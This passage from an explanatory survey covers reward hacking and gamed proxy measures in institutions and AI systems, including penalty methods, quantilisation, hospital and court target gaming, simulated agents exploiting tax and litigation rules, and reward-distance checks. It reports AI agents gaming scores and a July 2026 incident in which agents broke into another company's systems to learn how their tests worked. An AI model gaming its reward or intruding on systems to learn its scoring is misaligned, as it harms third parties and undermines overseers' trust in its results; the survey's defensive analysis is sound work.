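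How far a planner can safely go depends on how much data stands behind its score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward, which is roughly proportional to

√min(*K*, log *M*)

*K* is the largest KL divergence the designer allows, and *M* is the number of comparisons in the data. In tests with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula suggests letting *K* grow in step with log *M*. If the planner optimises further than that, the data can't support it.

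More data is unlikely to solve the problem. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log *M*, which raises the limit on the gain by about 41%. A planner trained on a few thousand votes, as in Democratic AI, should therefore stay fairly close to the rules it started from.

Reward hacking has persisted as models have improved. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes current systems that learn from proxies such as user ratings and automated code tests and find unintended ways to score well on them.

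### Stopping in time

If the goal rises before it falls, the planner could stop near the peak, which is 50 hours for the office, but finding the peak requires measuring the goal itself. Gao and colleagues could track the true score throughout because a program supplied it, while a benefit office may wait two years to learn that a refusal was wrong. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found would also give an observer little time to react.

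Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy regularly instead of stopping the planner for good. When the office spends 20 hours on speed, another hour on speed is worth about 0.11 and another hour on accuracy 0.06, so speed is the right thing to reward. At 50 hours both are worth 0.07, and the office should stop or reward something else. They prove that people who keep choosing the attributes that currently matter most gain at every step, provided the planner changes things slowly between reviews and never wastes resources. If it may waste them, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case. Annual budget reviews already work somewhat like this, but a planner that rewrites its rules every week would change far too much between reviews.

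*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that, under its assumptions, a policy optimised on the corrected proxy does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy.

### Staying close to the existing rules

A designer can also lower the planner's score when it moves away from a trusted policy, one known to be acceptable even if it isn't the best. For an institution, the obvious candidate is the existing rules, such as this year's tax schedule or the way officers currently decide each kind of file. People know roughly what those rules do, and the designer saw the proxy and the goal move together under them.

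In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this idea because they find the one by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the goal under the trusted policy. Hacking occurs if optimising that proxy leaves the goal lower than under the trusted policy. By this definition, moving the office from 20 hours on speed to 100 is hacking, but moving it to 70 is not, even though that is past the best point. At 70 hours the goal is 13.8, which is above the original 13.4.

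They prove that the proxy minus a suitable penalty is a lower limit on the improvement in the goal, and that a proxy more strongly correlated with the goal needs a smaller penalty. They recommend basing the penalty on the χ² divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. Both compare how often the new policy and the trusted policy take each action, but χ² rises far more when the new policy makes rare actions common. Suppose officers following the trusted policy refuse a certain kind of file 1% of the time, and the new policy refuses it half the time. The KL divergence is then 1.6 and the χ² divergence is 24. If the officers refuse only one such file in 10,000, KL rises to 3.9 and χ² to about 2,500.

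Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations policies lead to, not just their individual decisions. A court that raises its fees slightly every month may serve a completely different public after ten years, even though no single increase was large. The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin and a language model. In all four, it led to a better true reward than penalising differences between individual decisions. That penalty was also sometimes hard to tune.

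In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A penalty that only stops the planner early is still useful when nobody knows where the true score peaks, but its strength has to be about right. If the office's planner maximises √*s* − λ(*s* − 20)², a λ of 0.0012 stops it very close to the best point, 50 hours. If λ is ten times larger, the planner stops at 24 hours and gains very little. If λ is ten times smaller, it goes all the way to 100.

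A policy's distance from a trusted policy is also an unreliable sign of harm, since a very different policy can be good and a fairly similar one can be bad. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. Their detectors scored between 45% and 89%, where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance, and each fell below 60% on at least one task.

These penalties are also hard to apply to most institutions, because they compare probabilities and most institutions have fixed rules. If the law sets a tax rate at 22%, the trusted policy gives 23% a probability of zero, and even the smallest change to the rate makes both divergences infinite. The designer could instead treat the variation between districts, judges or past years as the trusted policy, or compare only results such as incomes and waiting times.

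The other difficulty is moral, because the penalty discourages reform even when the existing rules treat some people unjustly, and it discourages the most unusual reforms most strongly. A new institution, such as a market for AI agents, may have no existing rules to trust.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, some policies score arbitrarily high on the proxy while staying arbitrarily close to the trusted policy and achieving no more of the goal than that policy does.

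An office might be scored on the money it saves per case. Under the existing rules, recording errors inflate that figure by more than $10,000 in one case out of 100 million. A planner that steers one case in 1,000 into such an error raises the average by at least $10, with a KL divergence from the existing rules of about 0.01. If errors above $1 million occur in one case out of a trillion, the planner needs to steer only one case in 100,000 for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0002. The larger the error, the less divergence the planner needs for the same gain. The χ² divergence would be about 100 in both cases, so it works better as a penalty here, although it would also fail if the errors had even heavier tails.

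If errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, weakening the KL penalty raises the goal without limit, provided that the goal itself has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise conclude that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent of the goal in practice. An institution's data may also be much messier than a reward model's output.

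Designers can limit the effect of bad data by using a score with an upper limit. The quantity 1 − Gini can't exceed 1, however bad the data. Total income has no upper limit, so a single mistyped income could dominate it. Dominating equality times productivity would take two such mistakes, because the richest person's income has a weight of zero in that score.

### Choosing at random among good rules

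In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation as an alternative to searching for the best-scoring option. The designer starts with a pool of options that a trusted process would produce, such as reforms that experienced officials might draft. The planner scores them and picks one at random from the top few per cent.

Picking at random from the top-scoring 1% of drafts makes any draft at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it was in the original pool. If one draft in 10,000 would be a disaster, the chance of choosing a disaster is therefore at most 1%, even if the disasters score highest. In that case, a planner that always takes the highest-scoring draft would choose a disaster every time.

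How well the method works depends heavily on the pool. Suppose existing offices spend between 10 and 50 hours on speed, spread evenly, which gives an average of 13.7 on the goal. A random choice from the faster half averages 14.0, a small improvement. If the pool instead contains every split from 0 to 100 hours, the average is 13.3, and the top tenth by speed averages only 11.9, which is better than the 10 that a maximiser gets but worse than choosing at random from the whole pool.

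Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems when a planner chooses at random among options that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed enough, raising the threshold eventually makes the choice no better than an average option. Choosing from the top 10% may therefore be wiser than choosing from the top 0.01%, but a minister would have to explain why the government passed over the highest-scoring proposal.

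### Fixing part of the decision in advance

Another way to limit a planner is to take some decisions away from it. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who can't tell whether an AI system shares their goal. The designer fixes how many people in each group receive a treatment, and the system chooses only which people receive it.

In the benefit office with 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 qualify, a quota of 600 approvals prevents the planner from refusing everyone. With full information, a good planner approves the 600 who qualify. The worst possible planner approves all 400 who don't qualify and only 200 who do. Fudenberg and Liang count 1 for each correct approval and −1 for each wrong one, so the good planner scores 600 and the worst scores −200. Approving everybody without looking scores 200, so the designer stands to gain or lose 400 compared with doing that.

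Restricting the planner's information improves these odds. Suppose its only evidence identifies 200 of the unqualified applicants for certain, it cannot tell the other 800 apart, and it must approve 800 people. A good planner now scores 400 and the worst one scores 100, so the designer can gain 200 but lose only 100. However, the office needs to know beforehand how many people in each group qualify. If it gets that number wrong, the quota itself forces the planner to make mistakes.

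## How do the people and agents under the rules game the score?

Quotas, penalties and random choice restrain the planner but not the participants, who may change their behaviour once they know how the institution scores them. A measure that was accurate when the designer chose it can then become misleading, even if the planner never exploits it.

### When a number starts to matter

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it is supposed to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. One of his examples came from US police departments that had to show they were solving a large share of crimes. Some detectives let burglars confess to other unsolved burglaries in return for a lighter sentence. The share of solved crimes went up, but the burglars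 who confessed to the most crimes got the lightest sentences, and some had probably confessed to burglaries they did not commit.

Honest people can do similar damage, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of *a* for each unit of measured output, and looks for the bonus that maximises

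value of the work − cost of the effort − ½ × *r* × *a*² × *V*

Here *V* is the variance of the measurement error and *r* is how strongly the worker dislikes an uncertain income. With a single task, some bonus is always worth paying. But suppose a benefits officer must close files and check them for mistakes, and the office can count only closed files. If an officer on a fixed salary already divides the week well, a bonus for closed files takes hours away from checking, where they are worth more, just as rewarding speed alone did with the 100 staff hours. Unless the bonus also makes the officer work harder overall, the best bonus is zero.

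Holmstrom and Milgrom give this as one reason so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. The argument works only if officers do a reasonable day's work without a bonus. It also suggests splitting the job as a remedy, with one officer doing the countable work for a bonus and another doing the checking on a fixed salary.

### Buying books to get into school

The people an institution judges can also respond to its scores. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who can spend resources to change what the Jury sees. Their example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home. That number predicts success at school, but parents can buy books that nobody reads.

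Suppose the school wants children from homes that already had at least 100 books. Books cost $4 each, and every family thinks a place is worth $200, so it will buy at most 49 books to get one. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, families with 51 books buy 49 more and get in. If it publishes a threshold of 149, only families that started with at least 100 books will reach it, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

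Under this solution, a family with 100 books must spend $196 on books it doesn't need. The Jury's score leaves out that waste because it counts only correct decisions. The solution also depends on every family being willing to spend the same amount. If a poor family can spend only $100, it needs 125 books of its own to get in, while a family willing to spend $400 needs only 50. A rule designed to defeat gaming can therefore still favour families that can spend more on extra books.

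### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2001 the English health service began publishing yearly star ratings, which combined about 50 kinds of target into a single score for each organisation, such as a hospital or ambulance trust. Managers of organisations with poor scores risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) examine the effects in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

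Some of the improvement was probably real. In surveys, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. But the official figure for 2004/05 was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

There was also direct evidence of gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. A graph of response times should fall away smoothly, but in these services it had a spike at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19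 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe involved no false figures. A large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed, with follow-up care as the unmeasured task. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a history of the policy, cites research showing that hospitals also met targets by treating patients who had waited longest ahead of more urgent ones, with little increase in the total amount of treatment.

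Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Most of the evidence was found by chance, so the true shares could be higher.

### Courts that turn cases away

A court can raise its clearance rate by accepting fewer cases. If the court in the earlier example, with 1,000 incoming cases and 900 resolved, turns away 80 that arrive in December, its rate rises from 90% to 98% even though it resolves no more cases.

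Chinese courts did this for years, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog on China's top court, and China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law. The authorities eventually stopped ranking courts on such figures. Xinhua's *Courts accepting more cases after clearance quota removal* (2015) reports that one county court then accepted 676 cases between 21 October and 21 November, up from 311 in the same period a year earlier.

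That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a single county and another reform happened in the same year. Cao (2021) reports in China Daily that courts have had orders since 2015 to register cases immediately if the paperwork is sufficient, which would also raise the number. Cao adds that at the end of the year the top court was still finding courts that refused cases because they were under pressure to finish existing ones. That workload remains when a target is removed, so courts can still have a reason to refuse cases.

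Better data exist on US federal trial judges. The Six-Month List, published twice a year, shows each judge's cases more than three years old and motions pending more than six months. Miguel de Figueiredo, Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman studied the records of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and found that judges closed substantially more cases and decided more motions in the week before the list's deadline. The judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so publicity alone changed their behaviour.

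According to Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, the idea for the study came from Nancy Gertner, a former judge who worried that the list led judges to take steps such as dismissing cases they would otherwise have kept. A rush before the deadline shows that a judge's speed at that time is a poor guide to the rest of the year. It does not prove that Gertner was right, since people often finish good work at the last minute.

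### Simulated taxpayers

Zheng and colleagues report that high-income workers in the AI Economist also learned to pay less tax by earning much more in some tax years than in others, which moved more of their income into brackets with low rates.

This works if tax rates fall as income rises, as they did over part of the learned schedule. In the earlier simplified version, the rate is 60% between 39 and 160 coins and 10% everywhere else. A worker who earns 150 coins in each of two years pays 70.5 coins a year, or 141 in total. If the worker earns all 300 coins in one year and nothing in the next, the total is 90.5.

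Zheng and colleagues did not see this under the US federal schedule. But they measured the saving against a worker who earned the same average amount every year, and when rates only rise with income, uneven earnings can never reduce the total tax. If the rate is 10% up to 150 coins and 30% above that, a worker who earns 150 coins each year pays 30 over two years, while one who earns nothing the first year and 300 the second pays 60. The difference between the schedules is therefore partly arithmetic and doesn't prove that the workers were deliberately avoiding tax. Comparing how uneven their incomes were under each schedule would be a better test.

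The planner still scored higher than its rivals, because it had trained with workers who behaved this way. But two people with the same income over ten years could pay very different amounts of tax, and the score didn't measure this. Governments can prevent this by taxing average income over several years, though people whose incomes have just fallen might then owe tax on money they no longer earn.

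### Simulated lawsuits

*LegalSim* studies the problem in a simulated court case. Two software agents, a plaintiff and a defendant, take turns choosing from 13 kinds of step, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A file of rules determines which steps are allowed, and a simulated judge grants requests and imposes penalties at random, with probabilities that depend on the judge's strictness.

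The agents used permitted steps to wear down their opponents. In one pattern, an agent repeatedly made requests that were expensive to answer and offered to settle between them. Each request was moderate enough to avoid a penalty. Agents also used procedural rules to delay the case.

*LegalSim* describes such tactics as emergent, meaning that nobody programmed them. That is only partly accurate for the agent trained by reinforcement learning, because its reward encouraged it to burden its opponent. It gained 0.20 points for each unit of extra burden on its opponent and lost only 0.01 for each unit of its own. As plaintiff, it got 5 points for winning, the same as for adding 25 units of burden. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the rules allow these tactics.

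### The exploit score as a proxy

To measure this behaviour, *LegalSim* uses an "exploit score":

0.35 × cost inflation + 0.25 × calendar pressure + 0.25 × settlement pressure + 0.15 × rule compliance

Cost inflation is the opponent's fees divided by the agent's own. Calendar pressure is the opponent's burden divided by 1 plus the agent's own burden. Settlement pressure is high when an agent with a weak case makes many settlement offers. The last term lowers the score of an agent that incurs penalties.

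| Agent | Win rate | Score as plaintiff | Score as defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.25 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Language model | 0.43 | 15.8 | 5.5 |
| Learned choice of tactic, carried out by a language model | 0.57 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.74 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Counting a settlement as half a win, the agent that won least has the highest exploit score, about 30 times that of the agent that won most. A likely reason is that cost inflation, the ratio of the opponent's spending to the agent's own, has no upper limit. If an agent spends 50 and its opponent spends 100, the ratio is 2 and adds 0.7 to the score. If the agent spends only 1 and its opponent still spends 100, the ratio is 100 and adds 35, although the opponent is no worse off. An agent can therefore raise its score by spending little rather than by doing harm.

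A few extreme cases can also dominate the averages. In one set of 60 simulated lawsuits, the hand-written agent averaged 23, with a standard deviation of about 41. *LegalSim* also sets a low threshold, flagging any lawsuit that scores at least 0.6. If both sides have the same fees and a burden of 9 each, the first two terms add up to 0.575, so one or two settlement offers can be enough to flag an evenly balanced lawsuit. This may help explain why at least 70% of lawsuits were flagged for every agent and judge.

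A planner that had to write court rules that lowered the average exploit score would concentrate on the agent that usually loses. It could succeed just by making every step more expensive for whoever takes it, which would also hurt people with good cases. A better first term would be the opponent's share of all fees, which can't exceed 1. This share is 0.67 in the first example and 0.99 in the second. The designer would still need a separate measure of how much money the two sides waste in total.

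Even the win rate is an unreliable measure of which agent is strongest. In a league where every agent played every other, the reinforcement learner had an advantage only over the hand-written agent, the one opponent it had trained against.

*LegalSim* also states that stricter sanctions reliably lower exploit scores, but its summary table doesn't support this. As the judge's tendency to impose sanctions rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the average score went from 24.6 to 25.7, staying between 24.2 and 25.7. The margins of error are wide, running from roughly 17 to 33. An average dominated by one agent could hide improvements in the others. But when *LegalSim* compares a permissive judge with a strict one, only the agent with the learned choice of tactic shows a sizeable fall, from 1.18 to 0.90, and even that could be due to chance.

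The simulation's rules are coarse, its judges never learn, and nobody has checked its results against real cases. It is good evidence that software can find costly sequences of legal moves when its reward encourages them, but very weak evidence about how often this happens in court or which penalties would stop it.

### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to let participants game the rules during training, as Zheng and colleagues did. Hardt and colleagues tested a similar idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their classifier, which anticipated how spammers would change their reviews, was more accurate than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and its assumptions about how hard reviews were to change were somewhat wrong. But participants in training can use only the tricks the designer has made possible, and the tax simulation did not let them hide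 income.

Finding the best rule can also take too much computing. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost of a change is the price of the new position minus the value of the old one. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. A local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, can be hard to find too. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no algorithm can always find one in a reasonable time, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. These are worst-case results, so a planner may still do well in practice, but a designer can't count on it.

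Keeping the rule secret is harder than it seems because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak, outsiders can often work them out from past decisions, and the law sometimes requires openness. Bevan and Hood prefer to publish the procedure but leave the timing and details of checks uncertain. For example, drivers may know where the speed cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on.

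Rare random audits need large penalties. If a false waiting-time figure is worth $50,000 to a hospital and auditors check one hospital in 20, the penalty must exceed $1 million before cheating stops paying. If auditors miss half of the false figures they check, it must exceed $2 million. Such a penalty would leave the hospital with less money for patients, who did nothing wrong. Penalising managers personally avoids that, but may frighten honest managers who have made a mistake. More frequent audits allow smaller penalties but cost more, and a planner rewarded for procedural economy would count that against them.

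*LegalSim* suggests, but did not test, making abusive litigants pay by tying the split of legal costs to how unequal the two sides' burdens are. This could deter expensive requests, but it would also penalize some fair ones. A dismissed worker might spend an hour writing a request that takes the employer 100 hours to answer, because the employer has all the records. A court could exempt requests that a judge finds reasonable, but this would require more hearings.

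Designers can also change the measure regularly, so that a trick doesn't work for long. But this makes results harder to compare over time, and participants who want to comply may not know what to aim for. If the planner bases each new target on last year's results, people also have a reason to hold back. Soviet factory managers learned to beat their targets only slightly, since a large success would have meant a much higher target the following year. Participants could easily learn to do the same under a planner that learns from their past performance.

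The remaining option is to use the number without attaching rewards to it. Bevan and Hood quote a description of most performance indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they show where to investigate but don't give an answer. An office could send an inspector wherever its figures look odd and pay its staff the same either way. It would probably lose some real improvement, since waiting lists in England did shorten more than elsewhere in the United Kingdom. Whether to accept that loss depends on how much harm people can do in the areas that nobody measures, and in an eye clinic they can do a lot.

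### When the participants are AI agents

Software agents make several of these defences harder to use. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* notes that AI systems can change in days, while laws and habits take months or years. It also argues that a system that exploits past patterns undermines itself, because the harder it exploits them, the faster others adapt. If a tax planner finds that people in one bracket hardly react to higher rates and so raises their rates sharply, those people have much more reason to look for ways to avoid the tax. The paper argues for this position without testing it experimentally, but the tax example requires only that taxpayers can learn.

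Penalties are also harder to enforce on agents. Törnberg points out that operators can copy or replace their agents, so a bad reputation may have little effect. He wants institutions to hold an identifiable person or organisation responsible instead. He proposes, for example, a journal for AI researchers in which an agent's operator earns credits for reviewing papers and spends them on submitting its own. He expects the credits could encourage superficial reviews and collusion, and suggests having other reviewers check the reviews. These checks would use up some of the reviewing time that the credits were meant to supply. The journal is still a proposal, and Törnberg wants to test such rules by running matched groups of agents under different versions.

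In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents tried to learn about the scoring system itself instead of looking for gaps in the rules. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how the tests worked. Random audits will deter agents like these only if the agents can't find out in advance which cases the auditors will check.

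## How can a proxy be checked against the goal it stands for?

Spot checks and penalties may keep participants honest, but they don't show whether the score was worth pursuing. Designers can test that separately. Some tests need only the formula, so designers can run them before any training. Others need a trained planner, and the most expensive ones need real people to live under its rules.

### Treating the score as a measurement

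Social scientists often measure things they can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. They call these things constructs and have standard ways to test their measures of them. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these tests to computer systems. A system's designers first write down what they mean by fairness, then separately write the formula for measuring it, and look for mismatches between the two.

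A reliable measure gives the same result each time if nothing has changed. One respected New York teacher got 6 out of 100 from an automated rating and 96 the following year, which is better evidence of a flaw in the rating than of a change in his teaching. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window, so someone with paydays on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn two salaries in one month. The same mistake would distort the Gini coefficient. If four people each earn £1,000 a month and one of them has two paydays in the window, the Gini is 0.15 when it should be 0.

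A formula is valid if it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity, which a designer could apply to "fairness = 1 − Gini" as follows.

| Validity | Question | Answer for 1 − Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Often, but a fund nobody pays into ties with proportional shares |
| Content | Does the formula cover what the designer means by fairness? | It leaves out effort, need and procedure |
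| Convergent | Does it agree with other accepted measures? | Incomes of 10, 10, 10, 70 and 0, 20, 20, 60 tie, but score 0.65 and 0 on 1 − Atkinson |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | In the shared-pool game, it was high when groups ruined themselves |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the formula? | Under the most equal offers in that game, only 5% of groups lasted |
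| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people believe about fairness? | If one person does all the work and everyone shares equally, the score is perfect |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | It can reward levelling down |

By these tests, 1 − Gini is a poor measure of fairness, though it may be a good measure of income equality. Calling it a measure of income equality would have no downside and would make it harder for an official to call a tax schedule fair based on one number.

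Jacobs and Wallach give an example from US health programmes, which used software to select patients for extra care. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted patients' future costs instead. People with poor access to care cost less even when they are just as ill. Only 18% of the patients one such system selected were Black. Researchers found the problem by checking a single measure from outside the formula, patients' health, which differed between Black and white patients with the same predicted costs.

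These tests have no pass mark. Agreement between two measures can also mislead if both share a flaw. For example, neither the Gini index nor the Atkinson index measures how much there is to share. Rewards that use a language model as the grader need similar scrutiny, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to such graders.

### Scoring the rules nobody wants

A designer can also list rules that everyone would reject and work out how they score. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Nearly everybody would rather see a car stay parked than crash, but the crash scored higher in seven of the nine published rewards the paper compared in this way.

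They also found that at least 13 of 19 publications rewarded particular ways of driving as well as results. One reward penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Paying a court for each preparatory hearing has the same weakness, because it also rewards a method rather than a result.

A reward can rank outcomes sensibly and still favour bad behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten still averages 4 points, more than a parked car. Parking scores better only when the chance of a crash exceeds one in six. Knox and colleagues recommend calculating such break-even points and comparing them with the risks people actually accept. For a benefit office,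 the designer could calculate how many days of delay lower the reward as much as one wrongful refusal.

The list for an institution might include refusing everyone, approving everyone, deciding by coin toss and never deciding. The designer should calculate the scores from the data the planner will have. Refusing every application scored well only because most wrongful refusals were missing from those data.

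If a bad rule scores well, the designer can repair the formula or ban the rule. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write formal descriptions of what a program should do, bans empty descriptions by giving them a score of zero. An empty description passes the checker trivially, so without the ban it could outscore an honest attempt that contains a mistake. A ban like this works only against tricks the designer has thought of.

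### Asking people to rank outcomes

Designers can show people pairs of outcomes, ask which is better, and compare the answers with the formula's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues express the result as a single number, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

(*P* − *Q*) ÷ √((*P* + *Q* + *X*) × (*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs on which the people and the formula agree, and *Q* is the number on which they disagree. *X* is the number of pairs tied only in the formula's ranking, and *Y* is the number tied only in the people's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

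Suppose people rank four outcomes of the four-member fund in the order below, with the best first.

| Final coins | 1 − Gini | Total + 0.5 × poorest | Total + 2 × poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 10, 10 | 0.96 | 47 | 62 |
| 20, 8, 8, 8 | 0.80 | 48 | 60 |
| 16, 6, 6, 6 | 0.78 | 37 | 46 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 0.80 | 24 | 30 |
| **Coefficient** | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1 |

The Gini formula ranks four of the six pairs as people do, reverses one and ties one, which gives a coefficient of 3 ÷ √30 = 0.55. The last formula gets a perfect 1 on these outcomes, but none of them shows who did the work, so the coefficient can't reveal that the formula ignores effort. Designers should include pairs that are likely to expose a fault, such as the same coins with different amounts of work, or the same decision with and without a hearing.

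There is some evidence that the coefficient helps. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 specialists to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and five did not. Programs trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that did not. The groups were tiny, and the "expert" whose preferences the specialists had to match was one of the researchers. The study also assumed that the eight measures were the right ones, so it only supports using rankings to set weights. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, missing measures did more damage than wrong weights.

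Institutions also have to satisfy more than one expert. Applicants, officials and taxpayers may rank the same pair differently, so it makes sense to calculate a coefficient for each group as well as for the average. The same rule can also be described as "everyone gets an equal share" or "the richest member loses eight coins", and people's answers may depend on which wording they see.

### How far apart are two rewards?

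Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, compare two rewards directly with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). This is hard because two formulas can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour. For example, behaviour doesn't change if every reward is doubled, or if the planner receives a bonus that it always has to give back. If an office gains 5 points when a file enters the "checked" pile and loses them when the file leaves, it can't gain points overall by moving files in and out.

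EPIC removes these harmless differences before it compares anything:

1. Draw a sample of steps. Each step consists of a situation *s*, an action *a* and the next situation *s*′.
2. Cancel the repayable bonuses by replacing each reward with *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ × (average reward from *s*′) − (average reward from *s*) − γ × (overall average reward). Here γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now.
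3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1. Suppose the goal is to give the poorest member as much as possible, and the planner makes a single choice among the four outcomes in the table. The correlation between that goal and 1 − Gini is 0.77, so the distance is 0.34. If the designer forgets to include the outcome where nobody pays in, the distance falls to 0.22, and the proxy looks better only because the sample no longer contains the outcome it scores least accurately.

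Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much the planner can lose by optimising the proxy instead of the true reward:

loss ≤ 16 × *K* × typical reward per step × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

*K* is large if the trained planner often does things that are rare in the sample. The limit holds even if the environment later changes, which is valuable for institutions, but it is loose. With γ at 0.95 and *K* at its minimum of 1, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 3.2 times the typical reward, out of a total of about 20 times that reward. At a distance of 0.34, the limit is 109 times the typical reward, so it guarantees nothing.

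A reward called Mirage shows how much the measured distance from the true reward depends on the sample of movements. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real destination. The distance was only 0.017 with a sample of random movements and almost zero with expert movements. It was 0.397 with a mixture of the two, because the mixture reached the remote spot often enough. A program trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward when −5.2 was possible, which is about as bad as the distance of 0.397 suggests.

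Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. They are also calculated in three steps:

1. Pick any fixed policy. For each action, calculate how much more or less total reward the planner can expect if it takes that action once and then follows the fixed policy.
2. Divide these numbers by their overall size, so that the scale of the reward no longer matters.
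3. Measure the distance between the two sets of results.

If the STARC distance between a proxy and the goal is small, the planner can lose only a small share of the achievable reward by moving to a policy the proxy ranks higher. If the distance is large, at least one such move loses a lot. EPIC only limits the loss when the distance is small, and its limit depends on the size of the rewards, not on how much the planner could achieve. The STARC distance is zero only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order. That is essentially the standard for an unhackable proxy, and STARC also measures how far a proxy is from meeting it.

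Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a larger task with a robot arm, the estimated distances put the rewards in the right order but were far too high. For example, the estimate was 0.90 between a reward and a disguised copy of itself, which should have a distance of 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to samples that cover few of the possible steps.

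Both distances need a reference reward to compare the proxy with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. A designer who had a correct formula for fairness would train the planner on that instead of a proxy. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a language model's goal from its behaviour, and it has the same problem in its final check, which compares training on the inferred reward with training on the true one.

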